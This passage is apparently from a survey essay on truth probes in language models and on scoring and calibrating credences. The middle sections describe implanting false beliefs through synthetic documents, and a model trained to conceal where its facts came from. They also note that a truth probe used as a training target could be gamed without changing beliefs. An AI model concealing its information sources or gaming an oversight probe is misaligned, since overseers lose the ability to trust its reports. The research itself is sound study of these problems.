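At layer 25, a probe trained on single-operation sums scored 0.96 on average on the statements about one or two facts, which is surprising if each subject has a separate mark of truth. But a probe trained on counting among two cities scored 0.57 on counting among five, while a probe trained on the five-city task itself scored 0.82. So the activations did contain information about which five-city statements were true, but not along the direction the two-city probe used.

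With longer sums, even probes trained on the task did badly. The model may mark the truth of these sums in a way that a linear probe misses, or it may never have computed the answer. Poulis and colleagues didn't compare the probes with the model's own answers, which would have helped to decide between these explanations.

The truth direction also depends on the model's task. When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before the statement, the direction for simple facts became almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. A probe that correctly reads a model's beliefs when the model is only processing a sentence may therefore misread them when someone asks the model a question.

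### Statements that are neither

A probe with one direction has to place every statement somewhere between true and false, even one the model has no information about. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, added a third class, using statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They tested 16 models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. The usual two-way probes often confidently classified the invented statements as true or false, although the researchers had given them a way to abstain.

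They therefore trained one probe to separate true statements from all others, a second for false statements and a third for statements that are neither, then combined the three. The combined probe, which looks at every token, not just the last, was more accurate and transferred better to new topics. The directions for "true" and "false" were not opposites. A measure that would be 1 if they lay on a single line, and can be at most 2, was 1.93.

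Part of this result may follow from the design. Suppose true and false statements sit at opposite ends of a line and invented ones sit off to the side. The best direction for separating true statements from the other two groups then tilts away from the invented ones. The best direction for separating false statements does too, so the two directions are not exact opposites. The result is good evidence that models need more than one dimension to represent all three groups, but the extra dimension might only reflect whether the names are familiar. A better test would use statements whose words are familiar but whose truth nobody knows, such as "The number of stars in the Milky Way is even".

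### How far the studies disagree

The most favorable results come from *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026), which applied Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria to real models. Large models did well on accuracy, and pushing their activations along the probes' directions reliably changed their behavior. Probes trained on varied data found directions that worked across subjects, but coherence was only moderate. The signals were especially promising in individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs under some standard philosophical accounts, whereas Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that common probes don't find a reliable truth direction.

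The choice of layer explains some of the conflict, but not the original failure on negated sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann probed the last, fourth-last and eighth-last of 60 layers, far beyond the early layers where Poulis and colleagues found the reversal. The final layers may mostly serve to choose the next token, which would make truth harder to read there. Levinstein and Herrmann also probed an older model, LLaMA 30B, and used small neural networks as probes, which can pick up more accidental patterns than linear probes can.

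Training probes on both plain and negated sentences helps a lot. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares Marks and Tegmark's published probes with a classifier that sees only the wording of each statement. Both learned from plain and negated sentences about cities and were tested on negated sentences about Spanish translations. The classifier was right half the time, while the probes were right 96 percent of the time on Llama-2-13B and 99 percent on Llama-2-70B. But when the probes were trained on number comparisons that used "larger" and tested on ones that used "smaller", they were right only 7 percent of the time on the 13B model and 55 percent on the 70B model.

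Newer models also give cleaner results on simple statements. In *Social Priors* (2026), a general truth direction from layer 49 of Qwen3-32B perfectly separates true from false, both among plain statements and among negated ones. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that probes trained on simple statements in Llama-3.1-8B also worked on statements joined by "and", and somewhat less well on those joined by "or".

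There is good evidence that recent models internally mark simple statements as true or false, including statements with "not", once the text has passed through enough layers. There is much weaker evidence that a single mark covers every kind of claim. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much a probe must do to count as having found truth. A direction that separates true statements about cities from false ones passes most of the tests, but fails if it must also handle statements about cities that don't exist.

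### True or widely believed

All the probes trained on labels share a more serious problem, which is also the weakness of the accuracy criterion: on statements whose truth is easy to agree on, a mark for popular belief would pass as a mark for truth. To tell the two apart, researchers need the two mixed cases in this table:

| | Most people believe it | Most people don't believe it |
|---|---|---|
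| True | Paris is in France | Humans have more than five senses |
| False | Humans have exactly five senses | Paris is in Australia |

Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse. Azaria and Mitchell's scientific facts, for example, included the popular error that humans have five senses. If a data set labels such errors as true, a probe that tracks popular belief will score higher on it than one that tracks truth.

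Dropping the labels, as Burns and colleagues did, doesn't solve this. For any statement x and any property P of statements, probability theory gives

Pr(x and P(x)) + Pr(not x, or not P(x)) = 1.

If P is "most people believe it", a mark for "true and widely believed" is therefore as consistent as a mark for "true".

An accurate probe may also fail to reveal what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts stock prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but they are not what he believes. To learn what he believes, we would look at which stocks he buys. Similarly, for a model, we would check how it uses the state that the probe reads.

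Negated sentences help separate truth from what people are likely to say. Hardly anyone writes that Paris is not in Australia, and "Paris" appears with "France" much more often than with "Australia". A probe that marks "Paris is not in Australia" as true and "Paris is not in France" as false is therefore tracking more than which words appear together.

### Old misconceptions

Outdated beliefs let researchers vary who believes a claim while keeping its truth the same. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play 15 characters from the past, including Darwin. For each character, they collected false claims that people of the time accepted, such as that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether, and false claims on the same topics that those people would have rejected. The direction that best separated the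 two groups was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine −0.003), so the truth probe was not just detecting what someone of that era would have believed.

The probe's readings could also differ from what the model said. Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in each character's voice, after which it identified itself as the character 98.4 percent of the time. The probe's score for the old misconceptions rose by only 0.05, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. When the researchers had the model assert one of these misconceptions and then asked whether it was sure, it stood by the claim only 14.2 percent of the time.

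Training a model on harmful advice, which can make it malicious in general, moved the mark much further. The probe's scores for false claims that denied or excused historical atrocities rose by 0.28, and across all the topics tested, the model defended its false claims 56 percent of the time. The mark seems to loosely reflect how committed a model is to a claim. In the role-playing experiment, the correlation across individual statements between the probe's score and whether the model defended the claim was only 0.21.

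These tests can't distinguish truth from what people believe now, because almost everyone who knows about the aether theory today also knows it is false. A mark that meant "modern sources accept this" would have given the same results.

### Teaching a model something false

Researchers can also create the mixed cases by teaching a model something they know to be false. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, generated documents such as news articles and textbook passages that treated a false claim as established. One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 such documents for each claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The model then used the higher temperature in related tasks, such as writing code for an oven, and usually defended the false claims when another model argued against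 them.

For most of the 24 implanted false claims, truth probes trained on ordinary general knowledge classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false. The main exceptions were claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

Cakes still bake at 350 °F, so the model's internal mark had followed the documents rather than the world. The mark therefore doesn't detect truth directly, but it behaves as we should expect a belief to, since a person who had read only those documents would also believe that cakes bake at 450 °F. The result doesn't show whether the model marks the claim as true or as what people think, because everyone in the documents accepts the higher temperature. Documents in which most bakers believe the temperature is 450 °F but careful tests favor 350 °F would distinguish these two possibilities.

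The internal mark can change from false to true without the model forming a lasting belief. Persuasive instructions in the prompt also made the probes label false claims as true, but the model often gave those claims up when challenged.

Slocum and colleagues also tried a stricter test on a smaller model. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, added 20 facts they hadn't implanted, and looked for any direction that separated false from true. They trained each probe on 59 of the facts and tested it on the remaining one. The probes picked out most of the implanted falsehoods but missed all the false claims about events after the model's original training and three of the five about earlier events.

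Even if a probe can separate an implanted claim from real knowledge, the model may still believe the claim. The synthetic documents used more words of surprise than ordinary web pages do, and a probe could detect traces of that. The implanted true facts guard against some differences of this kind, but not all.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, read activations without training a probe on true and false statements. They translated the activations in the middle layers into words and measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared while the model processed an answer. When the prompt contained a false fact, the original Qwen3-8B showed many such words. A model trained on documents about one false fact showed few for that fact but more for other false facts. They also trained a model to accept whatever fact appeared in a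 special slot in the prompt, and it showed no sign of treating false facts in that slot as false.

They then rewarded this last model for using such facts without mentioning the prompt. Its behavior looked more like belief afterward, but it may only have learned not to mention where the fact came from. Any truth probe that developers used as a training target would have the same problem, because training could change the probe's output without changing what the model believes.

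### Claims that nobody can check

When a probe trained on easy cases is applied to hard ones, it might report the AI's own view, like the direct translator in the diamond vault example, or what people would conclude, like the human simulator.

Researchers can practice this with implanted facts, because they know both what is true and what they taught the model. The people who labeled general knowledge for the probes would have said that cakes bake at 350 °F, yet the probes indicated 450 °F. The probes were therefore detecting something the model had learned, not what the labelers would have said. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to avoid a human simulator, but the result would be the same if the probes had detected a mark for what the model's training texts present as accepted.

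A method that works on implanted claims about cakes might still fail on a theft that depends on unfamiliar physics. A model could learn the implanted claims by reading, while a claim that nobody can check may require a long chain of reasoning. Probes trained on counting among two cities failed on counting among five. Researchers could make the test more realistic by using conclusions that a model has to work out for itself. They would train probes only on the easier cases, then check the probes' results on the harder cases against answers they had kept back.

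Even a perfect probe of a model's beliefs would detect false ones along with true ones. In the stricter test, the probes could not distinguish the most plausible implanted falsehoods from real knowledge. If a model had learned a similar error about something nobody can check, a probe might correctly show that the model believes it, but researchers would still need other evidence to find out that it was false.

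## When a degree of belief is correct

Suppose the warehouse robot gets a blurred picture of a label and forms a credence of 0.7 that the crate is on shelf 3. The crate is either on that shelf or not, so it isn't obvious what could make 0.7 correct.

### Chance, frequency or closeness

One answer is that a degree of belief of 0.7 is correct if the world contains a physical chance of 0.7. This makes sense in quantum physics, where the laws may allow several outcomes with different probabilities. It makes little sense for a crate already sitting on a shelf, because the uncertainty comes from the blurred picture and not from the crate. Arbital's *Probability interpretations* gives the example of a prediction market on the 2016 US presidential election, where the price might rise from 60 to 80 percent in a week as new polls came out. The traders' knowledge changes that fast, but a candidate's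 physical chance of winning probably doesn't.

Frequentists instead look at a class of similar cases. If the robot has read ten equally blurred labels as "shelf 3", and seven of those crates were on shelf 3, then its 0.7 is true. Anyone can check such a probability by counting, but somebody has to choose the class. Perhaps the robot reads blurred labels correctly 70 percent of the time overall, 90 percent of the time on low shelves and 50 percent of the time at night. A crate on a low shelf at night belongs to all three classes, and nothing about the crate determines which one to use.

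Some questions have no suitable class. The 98,765th decimal digit of pi is 0 or it isn't, so it has neither a physical chance nor a frequency of being 0. Yet someone who hasn't computed it would do well to accept a bet that wins $20 if the digit is 0 and loses $1 otherwise. Language models are often in this position. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that once a model has answered a problem, the objective probability that the answer is right is either 0 or 1. A predictor with limited information or computing power can still be uncertain.

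The remaining answer is that a credence describes its holder's uncertainty. It is more accurate the closer it is to the truth. This works for a single crate, an election or a digit of pi. But only credences of 0 and 1 are perfectly accurate, and the robot often can't know which to adopt. Frequentists also object that if a credence of 0.7 is neither true nor false, nobody can say whether the robot should have said 0.75 instead.

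Subjectivists, who hold this view, reply that the laws of probability leave less freedom than that. Suppose a coin with an unknown bias lands heads, heads, tails. People can dispute whether to start by treating every possible bias as equally likely, but anyone who does has to give heads a probability of 3/5 on the next toss.

### Two ways to measure closeness

Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, compares yes-or-no beliefs to guesses and credences to estimates. If a baseball player gets three hits in ten attempts, guesses of two and nine are equally wrong, but two is a much better estimate. An estimate of 3.27 hits can't be exactly right, but it may still be a sensible way to avoid being far off. Similarly, a credence of 0.7 in a claim is an estimate of a number that is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false.

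To measure how far off a credence is, let *x* be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and let *p* be the credence. The two most common measures are

Brier penalty = (*x* − *p*)²

logarithmic penalty = −ln *p* if the claim is true, and −ln(1 − *p*) if it is false.

Lower is better on both. They differ most when a system is confident and wrong:

| Credence in a claim that is false | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
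|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 1.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite |

Raising the credence in a false answer from 0.99 to 0.999 barely changes the Brier penalty, which is already close to its maximum of 1. The logarithmic penalty has no maximum, and it grows by about 2.3 each time the credence in the true answer falls by a factor of ten.

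The choice of penalty can change which system scores better. Suppose two robots assess the same ten claims, nine of which are true. One gives every claim a probability of 0.999, and the other gives every claim 0.65. The confident robot has the lower total Brier penalty, 1.00 against 1.53, but the higher total logarithmic penalty, 6.92 against 4.93, almost all of it from its one mistake. The Brier penalty suits a job in which being certain and wrong is only somewhat worse than being doubtful and wrong, while the logarithmic penalty suits one in which a single confident mistake could be ruinous.

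### Why honest reports get the best expected score

Both measures are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster expects the lowest penalty by reporting the credence it really has. For the Brier penalty, let *c* be the forecaster's credence and *r* the number it reports. It expects to pay (1 − *r*)² with probability *c* and *r*² with probability 1 − *c*, so its expected penalty is

*c*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *c*)*r*²

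= *r*² − 2*cr* + *c*

= (*r* − *c*)² + *c*(1 − *c*).

The report affects only the first term of the last line, and that term is zero when *r* = *c*. With a credence of 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.21 for an honest report and 0.30 for a report of 1. For the logarithmic penalty, setting the derivative of the expected penalty to zero also gives *r* = *c*.

Some reasonable-looking measures lack this property. Suppose the penalty is the distance between the report and the truth, so that reporting 0.7 gives a penalty of 0.3 if the claim is true and 0.7 if it is false. For a forecaster whose credence is 0.7, the expected penalty for reporting *r* is 0.7 − 0.4*r*. This is lowest at *r* = 1, so the forecaster does best by claiming to be certain.

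A proper score can still encourage wrong answers when it is combined with another reward. Damani and colleagues train models to give an answer and their confidence in it. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty on the confidence. If an answer has a probability *p* of being correct and the model reports *p* as its confidence, the expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², which is highest for the answer most likely to be correct. With the logarithmic penalty, an answer with an even chance of being correct has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. The model could instead get a reward of 0 by giving an obviously wrong answer with a confidence of 0. Damani and colleagues prove that a suitably scaled reward avoids this problem if the penalty has a maximum.

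There are infinitely many proper scores, and one way to understand the choice among them is to consider the decisions that credences are used to make. Suppose a system must decide whether to act on a claim, where acting on a false claim incurs a loss of *q* and failing to act on a true one incurs a loss of 1 − *q*. It should act if its credence is above *q*. If the claim is true and the credence is *p*, the system wrongly fails to act whenever *q* is above *p*. Adding up the losses over all those values of *q* gives (1 − *p*)²/2, which is half the Brier penalty. The same calculation for a false claim gives *p*²/2. The Brier penalty therefore gives equal weight to all thresholds between 0 and 1. A hospital that screens patients whenever the probability of disease exceeds 5 or 10 percent has reason to use a proper score that gives low thresholds more weight.

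Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, found that the choice of proper score also matters in training. They trained five copies of one language model to forecast news events, each with a different proper score. The copies trained on the Brier and logarithmic scores each did best on the score used to train them. The differences in overall accuracy were fairly small, and the main comparison used only one training run per score. All proper scores favor honest reporting of a credence the forecaster already has, but they can lead a learning system to form different credences.

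### An accuracy argument for the laws of probability

Measures of accuracy can also show that some combinations of credences are bad whatever the facts are. Suppose the robot has a credence of 0.6 that the crate is on shelf 3 and also a credence of 0.6 that it isn't. The total Brier penalty is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 if the crate is there, and the same if it isn't. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would give a penalty of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 either way. The robot can therefore know that the second pair is more accurate without knowing where the crate is.

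Joyce gives a less symmetrical example, with credences of 0.6 in a claim and 0.2 in its denial. The total penalty is 0.20 if the claim is true and 1.00 if it is false. With 0.7 and 0.3, the penalties fall to 0.18 and 0.98.

A diagram shows why this always works. Plot the credence in the claim along one axis and the credence in its denial along the other. The truth is at one of two corners, (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the total Brier penalty is the squared distance to that corner. Credences that add up to 1 lie on the straight line between the corners. From any point off the line, moving to the nearest point on it brings us closer to both corners. If the two credences are *p* and *q*, this move reduces the penalty by (*p* + *q* − 1)²/2, whichever corner is the truth.

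When Burns and colleagues trained probes without labels, they penalized pairs of probabilities that didn't add up to 1. The penalty was exactly twice the amount this formula gives. *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) extends the idea to larger sets of related claims, such as "warm", "rainy" and "warm or rainy". Hess and Levine suggest that if no consistent set of probabilities is close to a model's apparent credences, the model may not have beliefs about those claims at all.

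The laws of probability require a credence of 1 in logical truths and 0 in contradictions. They also require that if two claims can't both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of the credences in each. Joyce, Richard Pettigrew and others argue for these laws roughly as follows:

1. Credences are better the more accurate they are, and a continuous proper score measures their accuracy.
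2. It is irrational to hold one set of credences if another set would be more accurate whatever the facts were, and no third set beats that one in turn.
3. For every set of credences that breaks the laws of probability, some set that obeys them is more accurate whatever the facts are. No set that obeys them can be beaten in this way.
4. So it is irrational to hold credences that break the laws of probability.

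The third premise is a theorem, which Bruno de Finetti proved for scores like Brier's. In 2009, Predd and colleagues extended it to all continuous proper scores that add up the penalties for separate claims. *Proper Scoring Rules and Domination* (Pruss, 2021) showed that the theorem also holds when the penalties aren't added up. An older argument for the laws of probability, also associated with de Finetti, was that people who break them can be led into bets they are sure to lose. Joyce wanted a reason based on representing the world correctly, since losing money isn't in itself a defect in a belief.

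### Objections to the argument

The first premise rules out the simple distance measure, and the argument would fail if it didn't. Suppose a crate is on exactly one of three shelves. A robot with a credence of 1/3 for each shelf is off by 2/3 on the right shelf and 1/3 on each of the others, for a total of 4/3. A robot with a credence of 0 for each shelf is off by only 1, even though it rules out all three shelves and the crate must be on one of them. On the Brier measure, the first robot is less inaccurate, with a score of 0.67 compared with 1 for the second.

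Defenders therefore need a reason to require a proper score, and that reason can't already assume the laws of probability. In 1998 Joyce started from general conditions on measures of accuracy. One was that if two different sets of credences are equally inaccurate, the set halfway between them must be more accurate than either. Maher, in *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism*, replied that Joyce's reasoning for this condition was invalid because it showed only that the halfway set can't be less accurate, which isn't enough for the conclusion.

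Joyce gave a different argument in 2009. He claimed that any credences that obey the laws of probability could be the only reasonable response to some evidence, such as learning that the physical chances equal those credences. He concluded that a good measure of accuracy shouldn't then make some other set look just as good. *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports the objection that the same reasoning could apply to credences that break these laws. Someone might learn from a seemingly infallible source that such credences were the only reasonable ones. Answering that no evidence could support them assumes what the argument was supposed to prove.

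This circularity may not matter much to an engineer who wants honest reports, since that is an independent reason to use a proper score. Given such a score, the theorem implies that for any inconsistent set of credences, some consistent set is certain to score better. The circularity is a more serious problem for anyone who hoped to derive the laws of probability from accuracy alone.

There may also be no single set of credences to switch to. A coherent pair is sure to do better than Joyce's pair of 0.6 and 0.2 if it gives the claim between 0.684 and 0.707 on the Brier score, or between 0.693 and 0.717 on the logarithmic score. Here, 0.7 lies in both ranges. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) explains, there may be cases in which no alternative is better on every acceptable score. Someone who doesn't favor any particular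 score might then have no clear reason to change.

Selim Berker objects to trading accuracy about one claim for accuracy about another. When the robot lowers its credences in a claim and its denial from 0.6 each to 0.5 each, one credence becomes less accurate. If the crate is on shelf 3, the penalty on the true claim rises from 0.16 to 0.25, while the penalty on its denial falls from 0.36 to 0.25. Joyce and Weatherson (2019), in *Accuracy and the Imps*, think the trade is plainly a good one. A claim and its denial answer the same question, so making the pair more accurate hardly seems like sacrificing one belief for another.

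Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson argue that the accuracy argument for coherence can conflict with the evidence. Suppose you know that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and you have a credence of 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. Every coherent pair that has a lower Brier penalty than yours however the coin lands gives heads somewhere between 0.53 and 0.57, so you would have to abandon a credence that matches the known chance. Keeping 0.7 for heads and lowering tails to 0.3 would make your credences coherent and match the chance, but if the coin lands tails, that pair has a penalty of 0.98, against 0.65 for the original. So the argument shows that something is wrong with the original pair, but we need the evidence to work out how to fix it.

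### When a belief changes the facts

The second premise assumes that the facts don't depend on what anyone believes about them. Suppose the warehouse staff look at the robot's screen before unloading, and put the crate on shelf 3 if the robot's credence that it will be there is above 0.5, and on shelf 4 otherwise. The claim that the crate will be on shelf 3 would then be true if the robot's credence in it were 1 and false if it were 0. Either credence would be perfectly accurate, so accuracy gives the robot no reason to prefer one to the other.

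The result about honest reports fails here too, because it holds only when the report doesn't affect the probability of the event. A robot that started with a credence of 0.3 could get a perfect score by reporting 1. Developers who reward a forecasting system with a proper score may therefore be rewarding it for influencing events as well as for knowing about them.

Beliefs can also make themselves false, as when a route planner predicts a traffic jam and drivers avoid it. Philosophers have constructed a case of this kind in which the most accurate credences break the laws of probability. A mind reader controls whether a claim is true. If your credences are exactly 0.8 in the claim and 0.1 in its denial, the mind reader makes the claim true, and your Brier penalty is only 0.05. For any other credences, the mind reader makes the claim false if your credence in it is above 0.5 and true otherwise.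 Credences of 0.85 and 0.15 would be more accurate if the claim stayed true, but adopting them makes it false and raises the penalty to about 1.45.

Joyce and Pettigrew respond by limiting the argument to cases in which credences don't affect the facts. Others hold that choosing a belief differs from choosing an action, so a belief's effects shouldn't count in its favor. A third group gives up the argument.

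Hilary Greaves's example of Emily tests how far the pursuit of accuracy can go. Emily can see a child on the grass, and ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If she is certain that the first child is there, each of the ten comes out with probability one half. If she is certain that the first child isn't there, all ten come out. She can therefore get one claim completely wrong and ten exactly right by denying what she sees, for an average Brier penalty of 0.09. If she believed her eyes and gave each of the other claims a probability of 0.5, her average penalty would be 0.23.

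Joyce and Weatherson answer that eleven claims are too few. Emily's credences also commit her to views about combinations, such as whether the first two children are both outside or both inside. When Joyce and Weatherson count every logical combination, her average penalty is 0.50 if she denies what she sees and about 0.25 if she doesn't. They admit that this reply doesn't cover milder cases. If raising a well-founded credence from 0.9 to 0.91 somehow made another claim certain, the change might well improve overall accuracy.

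### Closest to the facts or best supported

In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, the right credence before the draw that a particular ticket will lose is 0.999. If that ticket wins, the most accurate credence would have been 0, and 0.999 receives a Brier penalty of 0.998, nearly the worst possible. Yet 0.999 was the right credence to hold, because the evidence supported it. Someone whose credence that the ticket would lose was 0.001, because of a dream, would have scored far better without having a better reason.

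Physical chances and frequencies are useful as evidence, even though we rejected them earlier as what makes a credence correct. David Lewis's Principal Principle is roughly that if you know the chance of an event, and nothing else that bears on the outcome, your credence should equal that chance. Accuracy helps explain why. If the chance is *c* and your credence is *r*, the derivation above shows that you should expect an extra Brier penalty of (*r* − *c*)². We can often use frequencies to find the chances, or to set a reasonable credence when there is no chance to speak of, as with the blurred labels.

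Some philosophers hope to explain every rule about evidence in this way, so that accuracy is the only thing that ultimately matters. Christopher Meacham objects that the separate explanations rely on different and possibly incompatible principles of choice, and that some of those principles may not be purely about truth. Pettigrew (2013), in *Accuracy and Evidence*, considers treating a match with the evidence as a second goal, which in one version limits the credences we may choose when pursuing accuracy. On either view, a credence can be the right response to the evidence and still be far from the truth.

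The lottery is harder to handle with yes-or-no beliefs. Suppose a true belief earns 1 point and a false one loses 9. Believing a claim then has a positive expected score whenever its probability is above 0.9, so an AI maximizing its expected score would believe of each of the 1,000 tickets that it will lose. These beliefs can't all be true, since one ticket has to win. Credences of 0.999 that each ticket will lose are consistent, because they leave each ticket a 0.001 probability of winning, and these probabilities add up to 1. An AI that reports only "this ticket will lose" leaves out the probability that makes its views about all the tickets consistent.

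What the evidence supports may also depend on how much reasoning we expect. For someone without a computer, 0.1 is a sensible credence that the 98,765th digit of pi is 0. A perfect reasoner would have a credence of 0 or 1, because the definition of pi determines the digit. An AI that could compute the digit in a second but reported 0.1 would deserve less credit than a person without a computer who gave the same answer.

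### Which standard to use for an AI

After a single failure, investigators should first ask what the AI's evidence supported. If the robot gave a credence of 0.7 to the crate being on shelf 3 because the label was blurred, and the crate was on shelf 4, there may be nothing to repair. If the label was a legible 4, the same credence points to a fault in the program. Retraining a system after every miss would teach it to avoid reasonable credences that happened to turn out badly.

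Accuracy over many new cases matters more than reasonableness to anyone choosing a system to rely on. A robot with swapped camera cables may respond perfectly to the images it receives and still send people to the wrong shelf. Its beliefs could meet the evidence standard, but the customers would still not get their crates. Accuracy is also easier to test than reasonableness, as Herrmann and Levinstein noted for language models, because a judge needs only the credences and the outcomes.

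Whether a test of accuracy is fair also depends on which questions the judge asks. In an example from Joyce and Weatherson, Ankita is sure that there will be one storm this week and gives it a probability of 0.75 for Wednesday and 0.25 for Thursday. Bojan gives a storm a probability of 0 every day. The storm comes on Thursday. Bojan's total Brier penalty is 1 and Ankita's is 1.125, so he scores better, even though she knew that a storm was coming and he didn't. If the judge also asks whether there will be a storm at all that week, Bojan's penalty rises to 2 and Ankita's stays the same.

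After only a few outcomes, the most accurate forecaster may just be lucky. Suppose 1,000 forecasters enter the lottery example, each certain that a different ticket will win. One of them gets a perfect total Brier penalty of 0. A careful forecaster, who has a credence of 0.999 that each ticket will lose, gets 0.999 and comes second. In the next draw, the careful forecaster will again get 0.999, while the previous winner has a 99.9 percent chance of getting 2.

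## Calibration and what it leaves out

With enough outcomes, a judge can also compare a system's credences with frequencies. A forecaster is calibrated if 70 percent of the claims it gives a probability of 0.7 are true, and likewise for every other probability it uses. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, state this formally. Let *p*(*x*) be the forecaster's probability in case *x*, and let *y* be 1 if the claim in that case is true and 0 if it is false. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated if

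E[*y* | *p*(*x*) = *v*] = *v* for every value *v* that it uses.

The left side is the average of *y* over the cases where the forecaster said *v*, which is the share of those claims that are true.

Calibrated forecasts are easy to act on. In Gopalan and Hu's example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day has a loss of 0.1, and having none on a rainy day has a loss of 0.9. Carrying one therefore minimizes expected loss whenever the probability of rain is at least 0.1. Someone who has only a calibrated forecast can't do better than to apply this rule to the forecast without adjusting it. If it rained on 20 percent of the days with a forecast of 0.05, the forecast would be miscalibrated, and the same rule would leave people without umbrellas when they should have carried them.

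### Two calibrated forecasters

Suppose that 70 of 100 claims are true. One forecaster gives every claim a probability of 0.7. Another gives 0.9 to 60 claims, of which 54 are true, and 0.4 to the other 40, of which 16 are true. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their average Brier penalties differ:

First: 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

Second: 0.6 × (0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9²) + 0.4 × (0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4²) = 0.15

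The first forecaster knows only how many of the claims are true, while the second also knows something about which ones.

Statisticians split the Brier penalty into parts that keep these two kinds of knowledge separate. Let *s*ᵥ be the share of claims that receive the credence *v*, *f*ᵥ the share of those claims that are true, and *f* the share of all claims that are true. Then

Brier penalty = Σ *s*ᵥ(*v* − *f*ᵥ)² − Σ *s*ᵥ(*f*ᵥ − *f*)² + *f*(1 − *f*).

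The first sum is the calibration error, which is zero for both forecasters. The last term is the base uncertainty, which depends only on the claims and here is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The middle sum is the resolution, which measures how well the forecaster separates claims that are likely to be true from the rest. The first forecaster puts all the claims in one group, so its resolution is zero. The second has a resolution of 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.06, which lowers its penalty from 0.21 to 0.15.

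Now add a third forecaster, who sorts the claims exactly as the second does but says 0.8 and 0.5 instead of 0.9 and 0.4:

| Credences | Calibration error | Resolution | Base uncertainty | Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 for every claim | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.16 |

The third forecaster is miscalibrated, yet it is much more accurate than the first, which is perfectly calibrated.

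Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, describe forecasting as sorting cases into bins, which determines resolution, and then putting a number on each bin, which determines calibration. Wrong numbers are easy to correct afterward, for example by changing every 0.8 to 0.9 and every 0.5 to 0.4. Foster and Hart prove that a forecaster can make nearly the same correction as it goes along, by replacing each forecast with the frequency observed when it made that forecast before. In the long run, this removes at least the calibration error from the Brier penalty, whatever the outcomes are. Poor sorting can't be corrected this way, because sorting claims better requires knowing more about them.

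Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, show that every proper score divides in the same way as the Brier score. They also show that if a forecaster's calibration error shrinks to zero on the Brier score, it also shrinks to zero on every proper score with a maximum penalty, which excludes the logarithmic score.

### Measuring miscalibration

Few forecasters are perfectly calibrated, so researchers need to measure how far off they are. The usual measure in machine learning is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It is the average gap between a credence and the share of claims with that credence that are true:

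ECE = Σ *s*ᵥ|*f*ᵥ − *v*|.

The third forecaster's ECE is 0.1, because both of its credences are off by 0.1.

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*, show that ECE can jump when credences barely change. Suppose a robot has to judge whether there is a crate on each of two shelves, and only one of them holds a crate. If it says 0.5 for both, half of its 0.5 claims are true and its ECE is 0. If it says 0.501 for the full shelf and 0.499 for the empty one, each credence is in a group of its own. All of the claims in the 0.501 group are true and none in the 0.499 group are, so each group is off by 0.499. The ECE therefore jumps to 0.499, even though each credence has moved by only 0.001 and is now closer to the truth.

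Neural networks produce this situation all the time, because they output long decimals and seldom repeat one exactly. Researchers therefore sort the credences into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and compare averages within each bin. But the result depends on the bins. With an even number of equal bins, a boundary falls at 0.5 and separates the robot's two credences, so the ECE is still about one half. With an odd number, both credences fall into the middle bin and the ECE is 0. Błasiok and colleagues cite two studies of real models in which changing the number of bins could change which of two models looked better calibrated.

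As a repair, they propose measuring the distance from calibration, which is the smallest average change that would make the credences perfectly calibrated:

distance = the minimum, over all perfectly calibrated *g*, of the average of |*p*(*x*) − *g*(*x*)|.

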